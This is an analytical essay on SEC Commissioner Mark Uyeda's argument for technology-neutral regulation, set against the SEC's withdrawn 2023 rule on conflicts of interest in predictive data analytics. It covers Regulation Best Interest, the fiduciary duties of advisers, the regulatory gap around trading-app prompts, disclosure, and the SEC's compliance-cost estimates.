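# Mark Uyeda's case for technology-neutral securities regulation of AI

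## What Uyeda argued and the rule he opposed

Mark T. Uyeda is a Republican commissioner of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates US securities markets and the firms that work in them. Since 2023 he has opposed securities rules that single out artificial intelligence (AI) and similar tools. He argues that existing duties already address the conflicts of interest of brokers and advisers, and that rules aimed at particular technologies quickly become outdated, duplicate other rules and discourage firms from using helpful software. He developed this position while opposing a rule that the SEC proposed in July 2023 and never adopted.

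Up to five commissioners run the SEC. The president appoints them, no more than three may belong to one party, and they decide on rules by majority vote. Uyeda first came to the agency in October 2006 as counsel to Paul Atkins, then a commissioner and now the chairman, as he recalled in *Remarks to the 2023 Conference on SEC Regulation Outside the United States* (2023). He returned as a commissioner in 2022 and was acting chairman in early 2025. In that role he opened an SEC roundtable on AI on March 27 and spoke on April 8 at a conference that GRIP covered in *SEC Acting Chair Mark Uyeda on priorities with state security regulators*. He is now an ordinary commissioner again, and in November 2026 he opened another roundtable, on AI and machine-understandable data, according to Newsroom America's *SEC's Uyeda Opens Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026).

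The dispute concerns broker-dealers and investment advisers. A broker-dealer trades securities for customers or for itself and may recommend trades. An investment adviser earns fees for advice about securities and owes its clients a fiduciary duty, a legal duty of care and loyalty. Under Regulation Best Interest (Reg BI), a 2019 SEC rule, a broker-dealer must act in a retail customer's best interest when it makes a recommendation.

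Broker-dealers and investment advisers both have conflicts of interest, meaning they can gain by steering an investor toward a choice that may not serve the investor. Their conflicts differ because they are paid differently. A broker-dealer on commission gains when customers trade often. An adviser who charges a percentage of assets gains when a client moves money into the advisory account, even if the client would do better to leave it in a workplace retirement plan. The SEC gave both examples in *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), the release that set out the proposal.

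### The 2023 proposal

The SEC worried about scale. If the algorithm behind a trading app drifted toward investments that earn the firm more, the firm's chatbot and push notifications would spread the biased advice to many investors very quickly. The firm might not notice the drift, and nobody need have intended it. In another of the SEC's examples, an algorithm accidentally favors the firm's own funds because it uses up-to-date, lower costs for them and old, higher costs for identical funds sold by rivals.

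The SEC also cited its 2022 settled order against Charles Schwab, in which it alleged that an automated advice service marketed as free held a preset share of clients' money in cash because the cash guaranteed revenue to an affiliate. The case supports the proposed rule because it shows a conflict of interest built into software, but it also supports Uyeda's argument because the SEC pursued it under existing rules, as a failure of disclosure.

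Under the proposal, a firm would have had duties only where two definitions both applied. One was "covered technology", which meant any function, algorithm, model, correlation matrix (a table of how closely different quantities move together) or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". The SEC had machine learning and large language models in mind, but it wrote the definition to include fairly simple tools and tools that did not yet exist. A system that studies a customer's browsing and sends matching research reports would have counted, as would an off-the-shelf language tool that a firm licenses to write advertisements. A web page that shows only a balance and past performance would not have counted, nor would a chatbot that resets passwords, because they do not guide any investment decision.

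An "investor interaction" meant engaging or communicating with an investor, including by giving information, soliciting business or trading an account at the firm's discretion. For broker-dealers, "investor" meant people who seek services for personal, family or household purposes. For advisers, it meant every client and every investor in a fund the adviser manages. The definition applied to any medium, so a broker who took a model's suggestion into a face-to-face meeting was using covered technology in an interaction. It excluded order routing, trade settlement, and contacts made solely to meet a legal obligation or to give clerical support.

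The SEC deliberately wrote the rule to cover more than recommendations, which are all that Reg BI covers. Research pages and e-mail alerts about stocks on a customer's watch list could count as interactions. So could digital engagement practices, meaning the notifications, rankings, rewards and game-like displays that trading apps use to influence users.

A firm that used covered technology in an investor interaction would have had to do the following:

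1. Evaluate the technology for conflicts, including conflicts in uses that were only "reasonably foreseeable". This meant testing it before first use, before any material change and periodically afterwards. A conflict existed whenever the technology took any interest of the firm or its staff into consideration, however small.
2. Determine whether the conflict put the interest of the firm or its staff ahead of investors' interests.
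3. If it did, eliminate the conflict or "neutralize the effect" of it, promptly after the firm found the problem or reasonably should have found it. The one exception was a conflict that existed solely because the firm wanted to open a new account.

Eliminating a conflict means removing the firm's interest, while neutralizing it means keeping the interest but preventing it from biasing what the investor gets. Disclosing the conflict to the investor was not one of the rule's remedies.

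The proposal would also have required firms to describe in writing how they carried out each step and the material features of every covered technology they used with investors, and to review all this at least once a year. Firms would have had to keep records that included a list of the technologies with the dates of first use and of each material change, the methods and results of every test, the reasoning behind each determination, and a log of every time someone altered, overrode or disabled a tool. Broker-dealers would have kept these records for six years.

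The Commission voted 3 to 2 on July 26, 2023, to put the proposal out for public comment, as the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted in *SEC Proposes New Rules With Heightened Conflict of Interest Standards* (2023). Uyeda and the other Republican commissioner, Hester Peirce, voted against it.

### The dissent

Uyeda gave his reasons the same day in a short *Statement on the Proposals re: Conflicts of Interest* (2023). He raised several independent objections, some stronger than others.

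Uyeda's longest objection was that the proposal was "breathtakingly broad in its reach". He gave examples of progressively simpler tools: a spreadsheet "that embeds financial calculations", an application that projects retirement savings under different mixes of stocks and bonds, a simple electronic calculator and finally an abacus, which he thought "might be legally subject" to the rule.

Some of Uyeda's examples are stronger than others. The spreadsheet in the SEC's release modeled past correlations between business cycles and market returns to optimize the allocations a firm recommended, but Uyeda's wording makes it sound as if any spreadsheet with a formula would count. The retirement application is his best example, since a program that projects a client's savings clearly forecasts an investment outcome. A calculator is covered only when someone uses it for a similar purpose. The abacus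 is a joke, but a fair one, because the definition was not limited to electronic devices.

The proposed rule's breadth mattered because firms would have had to do much of the work even if they found no conflict. The SEC pointed out that the duty to eliminate or neutralize conflicts would affect only firms whose tools put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. But the testing, the list and the written descriptions would have applied to every covered tool, so a firm would have had to document why its calculator was harmless. The text of the proposed rule supports Uyeda on this point.

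Others with less reason to side with the industry came to a similar view. In December 2023, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which advises the agency on behalf of investors, considered a draft recommendation stating that the key definitions could include virtually all technologies (Nelson, 2023). Commissioner Jaime Lizarraga objected that the panel had taken the firms' perspective and made its claim "without much substantive basis". But Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw, another member of the 2023 majority, told the March 2025 roundtable that she had read the whole comment file and that many people had thought the scope inappropriate, though she did not say that she agreed with them (Crenshaw, 2025).

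Uyeda also argued that the rule was "wholly unnecessary" and its requirements "duplicative". The SEC had dealt with the conflicts of brokers and advisers in 2019, when it adopted Reg BI, issued guidance on the fiduciary duty and created Form CRS, a short document in which firms describe their services and conflicts to retail investors. The SEC had anticipated this objection and maintained that its rules would complement existing obligations and that any overlap was only partial.

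Uyeda partly conceded that the overlap was incomplete. If the proposal was meant for interactions that are not recommendations, he wrote, the SEC should have narrowed it "to address that perceived gap". This is the most important sentence in the dissent because it shifts the argument from whether to have a rule to how broad the rule should be. In its economic analysis, the SEC had considered a similar alternative that, for broker-dealers, would apply only to covered technologies used in interactions other than recommendations.

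He also repeated a line of his own, that "today's specific proposal will be tomorrow's outdated rule". Uyeda credited it to a speech he gave in London in May 2023, but the line does not appear in the SEC's published text of that speech, *Remarks at ICAEW Event* (2023). It is also hard to reconcile with his complaint that the definition was too broad. The SEC had made the definition broad so that it would not become outdated, and a definition that covers an abacus is unlikely to be overtaken by the next kind of model. The worry applies better to the process that firms had to follow. A duty to test before every "material modification" makes sense for software that changes a few times a year, but much less sense for a system that changes all the time.

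Uyeda also objected that prescriptive requirements, which dictate the steps a firm must take instead of the result it must reach, could produce a "check the box" mentality. He argued that vague terms combined with heavy compliance work might lead firms to "avoid innovation or efficiencies through automation", which would leave investors worse off. Regulatory Compliance Watch quoted him in *SEC Commissioner Uyeda talks AI and more* as saying that firms could spend "inordinate amounts of resources" on identifying and testing covered technologies. Both predictions are plausible, but Uyeda offered no figures for either in the dissent.

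His last complaint was more about the SEC's rulemaking process than about technology. He saw a pattern in which the SEC put "somewhat outlandish components" into a proposal, commenters focused on those, and the agency then adopted something else whose details the public had never fully seen. US administrative law allows a final rule to differ from the proposal if it is a "logical outgrowth" of it. Uyeda argued that a vague reference in the proposal, such as a request for comment, does not give enough notice to meet that test. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025, so his complaint was never tested in this case.

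Near the start of the dissent, Uyeda acknowledged "a potential dark side to AI" and concerns that it could harm market integrity. He did not say what form the harm might take or what the SEC should do about it. His point was that the proposal addressed conflicts of interest, not those concerns.

### From one proposal to a general position

On September 10, 2023, Uyeda spoke about AI in general to the North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), the body of state and provincial securities regulators. Before he joined the SEC, he had been chief adviser to California's securities regulator, as he mentioned in *Remarks at the SEC/DFI/NASAA Joint Public Roundtable* (2023). "[J]ust because something is new does not mean that regulators should fear it", he told NASAA, as quoted in FindKnowDo's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda Cites Benefits of AI for Financial Markets and Regulators*, and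 he added that novelty was no reason to stop financial institutions from using it. According to FindKnowDo's summary, he listed uses such as executing trades, managing portfolios, cutting costs and detecting fraud. XBRL International's *Modernising investor protection for the AI era* (2023) paraphrases him as wanting regulators to work closely with firms to understand the technology, and as expecting AI to help regulators make sense of large amounts of data.

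In *Remarks at the SEC Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence in the Financial Industry* (2025), which he gave as acting chairman, Uyeda summed up his position by saying, "Financial regulators should take a technology-neutral approach to regulation." That phrase is not in his 2023 dissent. He warned against "quickly outdated, duplicative rules", box-ticking and impediments to innovation, and cited the dissent as an example of this concern. The slogan "regulate conduct, not technology" would fit his view, but he did not use it in either text.

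Technology-neutral regulation attaches duties to what a firm does, whatever tool it uses. Both sides of the 2023 dispute said they wanted regulation that fits this definition. The SEC wrote that its proposal was "intended to be technology neutral", because it did not tell firms which technologies to use. Gary Gensler, then the chair, said in the SEC's press release (2023) that firms must meet their obligations "regardless of the technology used". Peirce (2023) did not believe the proposal was neutral and found in it "a hostility toward technology".

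The two sides were using "neutral" in different senses. The proposal put a neural network and a lookup table under the same duties, so it was neutral between technologies, but it treated firms that used a technology differently from firms that used none. A broker who pushed a high-commission product on a hunch would have owed only the existing duties, while a broker who did the same with the help of a model would also have owed the new ones. Uyeda's position requires neutrality in this second sense. His complaint about breadth conflicts with this, because the more tools a definition covers, the fewer firms escape it by choosing a different tool. A rule that covered even the abacus would be close to neutral in both senses. Uyeda could then still object to the burden of the procedure and the duplication, which are the stronger parts of his case.

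Uyeda has since extended the argument from brokers and advisers to the companies that issue securities. In December 2025 the Investor Advisory Committee proposed that companies define what they mean by AI, disclose any board oversight of it and report its material effects. In *Remarks by Commissioner Uyeda for Investor Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), he called the committee's decision to build on existing disclosure items "pragmatic", but he doubted that companies could apply a term with no agreed definition, and he feared that rigid mandates would burden small companies most. He said the goal should not be to use securities law "as a backdoor attempt to regulate AI", but he also did not want investors "left in the dark about material risks".

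In his March 2025 remarks, Uyeda framed a similar reservation as a duty. If AI creates gaps in the rules, he said, "it is the Commission's responsibility to address those gaps" or to issue guidance, without discouraging new tools or leaving investors exposed. He added that the risks may depend largely on the particular technology and how a firm uses it, and that the SEC should concentrate on "obtaining relevant data and evidence". His neutrality is therefore a presumption that facts could overturn. By Uyeda's own standard, the SEC would have to act if trading apps harmed their users through prompts that no existing duty covers.

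## The legal texts and the conflicts they already cover

Uyeda's claim that existing law was enough rests mainly on two documents the SEC issued in 2019: its guidance on the fiduciary duty of investment advisers, and Reg BI for broker-dealers. They cover most of the conflicts the SEC described in 2023, including those that arise inside software. But Reg BI does not apply when a broker encourages customers to trade without recommending anything, and both documents often allow a firm to keep a conflict if the firm discloses it.

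### The duties of advisers

An investment adviser's fiduciary duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, although neither the Act nor any SEC rule defines it. The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides it into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty covers the whole relationship between adviser and client. They can agree on the scope of the adviser's services, but the client cannot waive the duty. A footnote in the interpretation confirms that the duty applies to "robo-advisers", automated services that give investment advice online.

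Under the duty of care, the adviser must give advice that is in the client's best interest. For a retail client, this means asking about the client's finances, experience and goals. The adviser must also investigate an investment well enough to avoid relying on materially wrong or incomplete information, and must monitor the client's position as often as the agreed service requires. Cost is only one factor, so an adviser can recommend an expensive fund if it reasonably concludes that other features outweigh the price for that client.

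The duty of loyalty forbids the adviser from putting its own interest ahead of the client's. The adviser must eliminate or disclose every conflict that might incline it, "consciously or unconsciously", toward biased advice. This wording matters for software because it covers unintended bias. The SEC also cited court decisions holding that simple negligence is enough to violate one of the Act's antifraud provisions.

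Disclosure deals with a conflict only if it lets the client give informed consent. It must be specific, so an adviser that already receives payments from certain funds cannot write that it "may" have a conflict. The adviser does not have to check that each client understood, and a client can consent by keeping the adviser after receiving the disclosure. But the adviser cannot rely on that consent if it knew, or should have known, that the client did not understand. Some conflicts are too complex or extensive to explain, which the SEC thought especially likely with retail clients. In those cases, the adviser should eliminate the conflict or reduce it until disclosure and consent become possible.

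When a client validly consents to a conflict, the conflict itself is not a breach, but the advice must still be in the client's best interest. An adviser who has disclosed that a fund pays them well still cannot recommend that fund to a client it does not suit.

### The duties of broker-dealers

Reg BI is narrower. *Regulation best interest*, its text in the eCFR (the government's online code of federal regulations), imposes a duty when a broker-dealer or a member of its staff recommends a securities transaction, an investment strategy or a type of account to a retail customer. A retail customer is a person who receives the recommendation and uses it mainly for personal, family or household purposes. The duty applies at the time of the recommendation, so the rule does not impose an adviser's general duty to keep monitoring. The rule does not define "recommendation", although much of the dispute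 over trading apps depends on what that word means.

A broker-dealer satisfies the duty by meeting four obligations:

1. **Disclosure.** By the time it makes the recommendation, the firm must give the customer a full and fair written account of the material facts about its services, fees and conflicts.
2. **Care.** The firm must use reasonable diligence to understand the risks, rewards and costs of what it recommends. It must have a reasonable basis to believe that the recommendation is in this particular customer's best interest and does not put the firm's interest first. A series of recommendations must not add up to excessive trading.
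3. **Conflict of interest.** The firm must have and enforce written policies to identify its conflicts and at least disclose them. Some conflicts need more than disclosure. The firm must mitigate incentives that tempt individual staff to put themselves or the firm first. If it offers only a limited range of products, it must prevent that limit from producing recommendations that favor the firm. It must also eliminate sales contests, quotas and bonuses for selling particular securities within a limited period.
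4. **Compliance.** The firm must have and enforce written policies reasonably designed to achieve compliance with the whole rule.

### Three hypothetical cases

Suppose an automated adviser's model gives extra weight to funds that pay the adviser more. The fiduciary duty applies even if the weighting is unintentional. The adviser has to remove the weighting or disclose it clearly enough for clients to consent, for example by explaining which funds pay it and that the model favors them. If the weighting changes in ways a retail client could not follow, the adviser should remove it or simplify it until clients can understand the disclosure. In any case, the adviser cannot use the payment to justify recommending a more expensive fund, because the payment does nothing for the client.

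Under the 2023 proposal, the same adviser would have had to test the model and decide whether the weighting put its own interest ahead of its clients'. If it did, the adviser would have had to remove the payments from the model or offset their effect, and disclosing the conflict would not have been enough. The existing duty already forbids advice that puts the adviser first, which narrows the practical difference. The difference matters most when the favored fund is reasonable but slightly worse than another, and the adviser can defend it by pointing to some other feature.

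Suppose a broker's chatbot tells a customer to buy a particular stock, which the firm owns and wants to sell. This is a recommendation even on a narrow reading, so Reg BI applies. The firm must disclose its interest in writing by the time the chatbot makes the recommendation. It also needs a reasonable basis for believing that the stock is in this customer's best interest, given details such as age, other investments and tolerance for risk. The firm would probably breach the rule if its chatbot recommended stocks without using such information, even if the firm had nothing to gain.

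Reg BI's duty to mitigate conflicts covers only incentives that affect a "natural person", such as a salesperson's commission. It would apply to the chatbot only if the firm rewarded the staff who run it for the sales it makes. For the firm's own interest in selling the stock, the conflict obligation requires only disclosure. The customer's main protection is the care obligation, which forbids a recommendation that puts the firm's interests ahead of the customer's. The 2023 proposal would have prohibited much the same outcome, but it would also have required the firm to test the chatbot for bias before launch and to eliminate or neutralize any bias that favored the firm over the customer.

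Finally, suppose a trading app uses a model to decide when to send each customer messages such as "Markets are moving today". The messages name no security, but they lead customers to trade more, and the firm earns money on each trade. On the usual reading, the firm has not recommended a transaction or a strategy, so Reg BI does not require it to consider the customer's interest or to disclose that it timed the messages to increase trading.

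Other rules still apply to the app. The SEC listed the general ban on fraud and the rules of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, on supervision and communications with the public. These rules help if a message is misleading, but a truthful message that leads someone to trade too often would probably comply with them. An adviser that sent its clients the same messages, however, would be subject to its fiduciary duty, which covers the whole relationship.

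The 2023 proposal would have covered the app. The SEC listed higher trading volume and frequency among the behaviors that a covered technology might influence. It suggested that firms could measure the effect of a conflict with A/B testing, which compares two versions of a system that differ in one respect. If the messages put the firm's revenue ahead of customers' interests, the firm would have had to stop optimizing them for trading or cancel out the effect.

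### The gap for interactions that are not recommendations

Uyeda's claim about existing law is weakest for trading apps, and some brokers rely on this gap in the law. NASAA (2023), which represents state and provincial regulators, pointed out in its comment letter on the proposal that Robinhood had told the SEC in 2021 that its "current customer engagement does not involve making 'recommendations'". Robinhood argued that Reg BI did not apply to its trading app because customers make their own decisions.

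NASAA disagreed about the law, arguing that an app that keeps prompting customers is making recommendations, "even if they are limited to recommendations simply to trade". If that is right, Reg BI already covers at least some of these prompts and the gap is smaller. In September 2023, NASAA also proposed a model rule for states that would treat a broker as recommending an account type, a specific security or an investment strategy if it used "any means, method or mechanism" to promote it. Even this rule might not cover a message that only tells customers the market is moving.

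Gensler had raised the same question in his *Prepared Remarks Before the Asset Management Advisory Committee* (2021), where he asked when a digital engagement practice that affects investors' behavior becomes a recommendation or investment advice. The 2023 proposal removed the need to answer it. Gensler argued in his *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics* that investors deserved protection from conflicted interactions even when these "may not amount to providing advice or recommendations".

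Uyeda argued that the SEC should have limited its proposal to any gap in existing rules. This is a strong objection to most of the proposal, because the automated adviser and the chatbot already have to meet a best-interest standard, and only the trading app does not. But Uyeda did not say what a narrower rule should require.

Nobody has written the narrower rule. When the SEC withdrew the proposal in 2025, it said any future action in the area would begin with a new proposed rule. That would address Uyeda's complaint about final rules whose details the public had not seen, but the gap remains until then.

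### Old duties in a new setting

Supporters argued that the proposal applied familiar duties to a new way of dealing with investors. Gensler, whose proposal Crenshaw also voted for, illustrated the conflict of interest with a childhood story. His mother dressed his identical twin, Rob, in red and him in green, and he said he might now react less favorably to green prompts. He asked whether an app that detected this and avoided green would be helping him make good investment decisions or raising the firm's revenue.

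NASAA made the argument in more detail. It reasoned that firms already have to understand the products they sell, so they should also understand the tools they use to sell them. It was particularly concerned about brokers who act in good faith but pass on biased suggestions from their firm's software. The point is strong because Reg BI's duty to mitigate depends on the incentives of individual staff, and these brokers have no improper incentive. The firm still has to meet the care obligation, but someone has to discover the bias first, which mandatory testing would have made more likely.

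NASAA also thought a rule would work better than having SEC staff issue guidance, examine firms, publish warnings and eventually bring cases, a process it expected to take years and produce inconsistent results. Its own examinations had found that many firms relied too heavily on disclosure to comply with Reg BI. That finding supports clearer instructions, but it could equally support stricter enforcement of the existing rule.

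"Old duties in a new setting" is accurate for advice and recommendations, but not for the trading app. A broker whose customers choose their own trades had no best-interest duty when it sent them notifications, so the proposal would have created one. In her dissent, *Through the Looking Glass*, Peirce asked whether the SEC had the authority to do this and whether it was "a backdoor attempt to expand Regulation Best Interest". The SEC relied on the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which allows it to restrict "certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes" that it considers contrary to the public interest and investor protection. Those words are not limited to recommendations, so the SEC had a reasonable argument. It never adopted the rule, so no court had to decide whether it had the authority.

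### Whether disclosure is enough

The two sides disagreed more deeply about disclosure. The SEC argued that disclosure might not work for technologies that constantly interact with investors, draw on huge datasets and learn from each person's behavior. It said an accurate disclosure could be long, highly technical and always changing. The Consumer Federation of America (CFA, 2023), an advocacy group, agreed that these conflicts of interest are too complex and change too quickly for the vast majority of investors to protect themselves.

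NASAA added two reasons why disclosure may not be enough. Investors can ask their broker to explain a risk that a company discloses, but when the broker discloses its own conflict, only that broker is there to explain it. And when a conflict is part of a model, investors may be unable to tell when it is affecting what they see. "Disclosure is not helpful when an informed investor cannot do anything about it", NASAA wrote. It noted that Reg BI's ban on sales contests already treats disclosure as inadequate for some conflicts.

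Peirce considered the SEC's reasoning on this point the most troubling part of the proposal in many ways. She argued that the disclosure system is based on the idea that investors "can think for themselves", but that the SEC was treating them as unable to resist psychological manipulation. She asked which other areas of regulation would have to change if people could not withstand tailored prompts. She also pointed out that earlier technologies had helped firms expand rapidly, and asked why the SEC was singling out the ones in this proposal.

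Her defense works well for a stable conflict. An automated adviser can disclose in a sentence or two that it earns more from certain funds, and a client can then go elsewhere. It works less well for prompts, since a customer may know that a prompt is meant to get her to trade and respond to it anyway. Even NASAA, which supported the proposal, asked the SEC to let firms address the more transparent conflicts through disclosure, though it wanted them to eliminate or mitigate subtle and dangerous ones.

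For advisers, the argument from complexity partly supports Uyeda. If CFA is right that most investors cannot understand a conflict, the adviser should already eliminate or mitigate it under the 2019 guidance. But the adviser initially judges whether investors can understand the conflict, which weakens this protection. When the SEC consulted on the guidance in 2018, Allianz Global Investors replied that it had not encountered a conflict whose material facts it could not fully and fairly disclose. A firm that takes this view will rarely conclude that it has to do more. The 2023 proposal would have removed this discretion wherever a conflict put the firm's interest first.

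Reg BI has no equivalent instruction for brokers. It does require "full and fair" disclosure, so a broker that cannot meet that standard would seem to have to eliminate the conflict. But the rule does not require the customer to understand or consent.

### Singling out technology while covering nearly everything

Uyeda's call for technology-neutral rules is in tension with his complaint about breadth, and Peirce's dissent has the same problem. She alleged hostility to technology, but she also asked the SEC's staff whether the proposal might be neutral because its definition was so broad.

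NASAA's proposed fix to the definition shows how hard it would be to satisfy both objections. NASAA accepted that cautious firms could waste time on spreadsheets and calculators. It suggested limiting covered technology to tools that could generate a conflict by predicting or guiding investment behavior. It reasoned that a person using a spreadsheet still has to form the intent and deliver the recommendation. The change would have largely answered Uyeda's complaint about calculators, but it would have singled out advanced models more clearly.

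Uyeda's two objections are consistent if he is objecting to defining a technology at all. A broad definition forces firms to document harmless tools, while a narrow one treats the same conduct differently depending on the software. A rule that defines the conduct instead avoids both problems. NASAA's proposed model rule for states does this, since its phrase "any means, method or mechanism" covers a phone call as well as an app notification.

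Uyeda advised the SEC to narrow the proposal, but the narrower alternative that the SEC considered for broker-dealers would have kept the definition of covered technology. It would still not have covered a broker whose staff, without using any model, phoned customers and urged them to trade. To follow Uyeda's principle of technology neutrality, the SEC would have to impose the duty on brokers who encourage trading by any means, including means that the 2023 proposal did not cover.

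## Estimates of compliance cost and experiments on investor harm

In March 2025, as acting chairman, Uyeda told the trade association for investment funds how he thought the SEC should judge any proposed rule (*Remarks to the Investment Company Institute's 2025 Investment Management Conference*, 2025). It should identify the problem and ask whether solving it is "squarely within its statutory authority", then ask whether the rule is likely to be effective and whether it is likely to be costly. He wanted rules that are "both effective and not costly", and he expected economic analysis to distinguish them from rules that are effective but expensive.

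In the same speech, Uyeda listed digital engagement practices among the pending proposals that concerned him, and said the SEC could withdraw or re-propose such rules. Three months later, the SEC withdrew the 2023 proposal, along with other proposals from 2022 and 2023.

Uyeda did not work through his test for the 2023 proposal, but it can be done. The SEC had a reasonable argument that it had the authority to adopt the proposal, though no court examined that argument. The other questions in the test depend on facts, and the SEC quantified only the cost. That makes the proposal hard to judge, because an expensive rule can be worthwhile if it prevents larger losses.

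### The SEC's own estimates

The SEC divided firms into "simple" firms, which use tools such as spreadsheets and basic algorithms, and "complex" firms, which use machine learning, language processing or large datasets. In its proposal (Federal Register, 2023), the SEC estimated that a simple firm would spend 25 hours finding and fixing conflicts in the first year, and a complex firm 350. It priced this work at $446 an hour, a blend of rates for six jobs that ranged from $383 for a senior portfolio manager to $523 for an assistant general counsel. It expected the hours to halve after the first year.

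The SEC estimated the paperwork separately, at 96 hours a year for every firm:

- 30 hours on policies and procedures, at $487 an hour
- 42.5 hours on written descriptions, at $446
- 5 hours on the annual review, at $446
- 18.5 hours on records, at $412

This comes to $43,417 a year. It includes the initial work of writing the policies and descriptions, which the SEC spread over three years. Adding the two estimates gives the following bill for one firm:

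| | Simple firm | Complex firm |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluate tools and identify conflicts | 10 hours, $4,460 | 100 hours, $44,600 |
| Determine which conflicts need action | 5 hours, $2,230 | 50 hours, $22,300 |
| Eliminate or neutralize them | 10 hours, $4,460 | 200 hours, $89,200 |
| Subtotal, first year | $11,150 | $156,100 |
| Paperwork, per year | $43,417 | $43,417 |
| **Total, first year** | **$54,567** | **$199,517** |
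| **Total, second and third years** | **$48,992 a year** | **$121,467 a year** |

The sum is approximate because the SEC made the paperwork estimate under a different law, the Paperwork Reduction Act, and some of the hours may overlap. The $43,417 is also an average, so it probably overstates the cost for a simple firm and understates it for a complex one.

The cost estimates still support Uyeda's complaint about box-ticking. Paperwork makes up about four-fifths of a simple firm's first-year compliance cost, and such a firm would save only $4,460 if it found no conflict to fix.

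The SEC expected the rule to cover 16,182 simple firms and 1,798 complex ones. (A footnote gives 17,719 simple firms, apparently because it counts every registered adviser as simple, including 1,540 that it also counts as complex.) Finding and fixing conflicts would cost these firms a total of about $461 million in the first year and $231 million a year after that. Paperwork would add about $780 million a year. By the SEC's figures, the rule would have cost about $1.24 billion in its first year and about $1 billion in each of the next two. To break even, it would have had to save investors a similar amount.

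The SEC's estimates for complex firms are probably too low. The SEC acknowledged that a firm with an opaque model might need to build a testing system or hire an outside specialist, but it put outside costs at zero in its paperwork estimate because it lacked the data to estimate them. It took wage rates from a 2013 industry salary survey and adjusted them for inflation and other factors. In his 2025 speech, Uyeda said that professional costs change substantially over time and that SEC staff were working to keep such estimates current.

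### What commenters said about cost

Six trade groups, including the Insured Retirement Institute (2023), made the most concrete challenge to these figures. Their members would have paid some of the costs. The groups said they knew of "at least one firm" that had counted tens of thousands of covered technologies. They calculated that if a firm had 30,000, the SEC's estimate of 100 hours for evaluating them would allow 12 seconds for each one.

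The arithmetic is right, and it exposes a flaw in the SEC's method, which estimated hours per firm without estimating how many tools a firm has. If that firm spent 15 minutes on each tool, the evaluation alone would cost about $3.3 million at the SEC's rate, instead of $44,600. But the example relies on one unnamed firm's count of its own tools and does not show what a typical firm would pay. The SEC also said a simple description would be enough for features unlikely to involve a conflict, though firms would still have had to test every tool.

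The groups also wrote that the proposal would trigger "billions of dollars of costs". They did not show how they reached this figure, but the SEC's estimates add up to about $3.3 billion over three years.

James Broughel and John Berlau (2023) of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group that opposed the rule, presented a lower cost for it than the SEC had. They repeated the SEC's estimates for finding and fixing conflicts but left out the paperwork costs, which were larger. Their more useful criticism was that the SEC had not estimated the cost of any alternative, including the narrower rule closest to what Uyeda wanted. As a result, there is no official estimate of what his preferred scope would cost.

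Uyeda's warning about "inordinate amounts of resources" contains no figures. Regulatory Compliance Watch printed it without naming or dating the speech, and it does not appear in his July 2023 dissent. The SEC estimated that the tasks he listed (identifying covered technologies, testing them and dealing with conflicts) would cost a simple firm $11,150 and a complex one $156,100. Those sums would not be inordinate for a large broker, but they could be for one with thousands of tools.

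Small firms are at a disadvantage because much of the compliance cost does not depend on how many clients a firm has. The six trade groups pointed out that an adviser charging 1 percent earns only $30 a year from a $3,000 account. At that rate, a simple firm would need more than 1,600 such accounts to cover its compliance bill in the second year. The groups added that advisers who serve small accounts can generally do so because of automation. The SEC accepted that compliance costs could favor large firms, but thought competition among software vendors might reduce those costs.

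### Evidence that such rules discourage innovation

The evidence for Uyeda's claim that the proposed rule would discourage innovation is mostly prediction. The rule never took effect, so nobody could observe whether it led firms to abandon useful tools.

Many of the predictions came from businesses that would have had to comply. SIFMA, a trade association for brokers, banks and asset managers, and the law firm Debevoise counted nearly 100 written submissions in their post *Using Technology to Benefit Markets and Investors*. Most came from institutions and industry groups strongly opposed to the proposal. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce called it "entirely unworkable". The Financial Services Institute warned of a possible chilling effect in *Recent Predictive Data Analytics SEC Rule Proposal Could Have Chilling Effect* (2023). PLANADVISER's *Does Anyone Support the Predictive Analytics Rule?*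 reported that Dan Gallagher, Robinhood's chief legal officer, called the proposal the worst thing he had seen from the SEC in his career. He objected in part because it might cover notifications about price movements. These businesses know their own systems well, but they had a financial reason to expect the worst.

The SEC, which had no such incentive, made a similar prediction. It wrote that compliance costs could lead firms to avoid some technologies "even if the technologies did not create any conflicts of interest". For example, a firm might use human staff instead of a chatbot, or update its software less often. The SEC also noted that the delay might lead firms to release fewer flawed products.

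For opaque models, the text of the proposal matters more than any forecast. The SEC said a firm could not use a model unless it could identify all the conflicts associated with that use. It suggested that firms could add features that explain the model's output, or controls on what the model produces, but recognized that a firm might have no practical way to show that a harmless model was free of conflicts. It considered exempting tools such as chatbots trained on large portions of the internet, where the firm had no reason to believe that the data favored it, but worried that firms would then avoid testing so as not to find problems. The proposal's text is the best support for Uyeda's claim, because the rule could have kept some language models away from investors even if firms were willing to pay for compliance.

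Evidence about other rules is less direct. The six trade groups cited a 2017 Deloitte study of the Labor Department's 2016 fiduciary rule, which raised the standard for advice on retirement accounts. The study covered institutions with 43 percent of US financial advisers. Of the participating institutions, 53 percent reported limiting or eliminating brokerage advice for smaller retirement accounts, which affected an estimated 10.2 million accounts holding $900 billion.

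This is evidence of what firms did, or at least said they did, and it shows that a conflicts rule can lead firms to withdraw services. But the 2016 rule put pressure on commissions rather than software. The figures also do not show how many customers lost advice altogether and how many moved to another kind of account.

A SIFMA survey covers a more comparable rule, the requirement that firms keep records of their communications. As summarized in Find Know Do's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Overhaul Communications Retention Rules*, respondents estimated that a narrower requirement would save the largest firms up to $5.5 million a year. The estimate suggests that prescriptive recordkeeping can be expensive, but not that it stops firms from adopting new tools.

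### Experiments with trading apps

The SEC did not estimate how much money conflicted technology costs investors. Broughel and Berlau argued that it had offered one enforcement case, many public comments and a good deal of theory. They accepted that the SEC had cited research linking frequent trading to lower returns, but said the agency had not shown that predictive technology caused the trading or defined how much trading is excessive.

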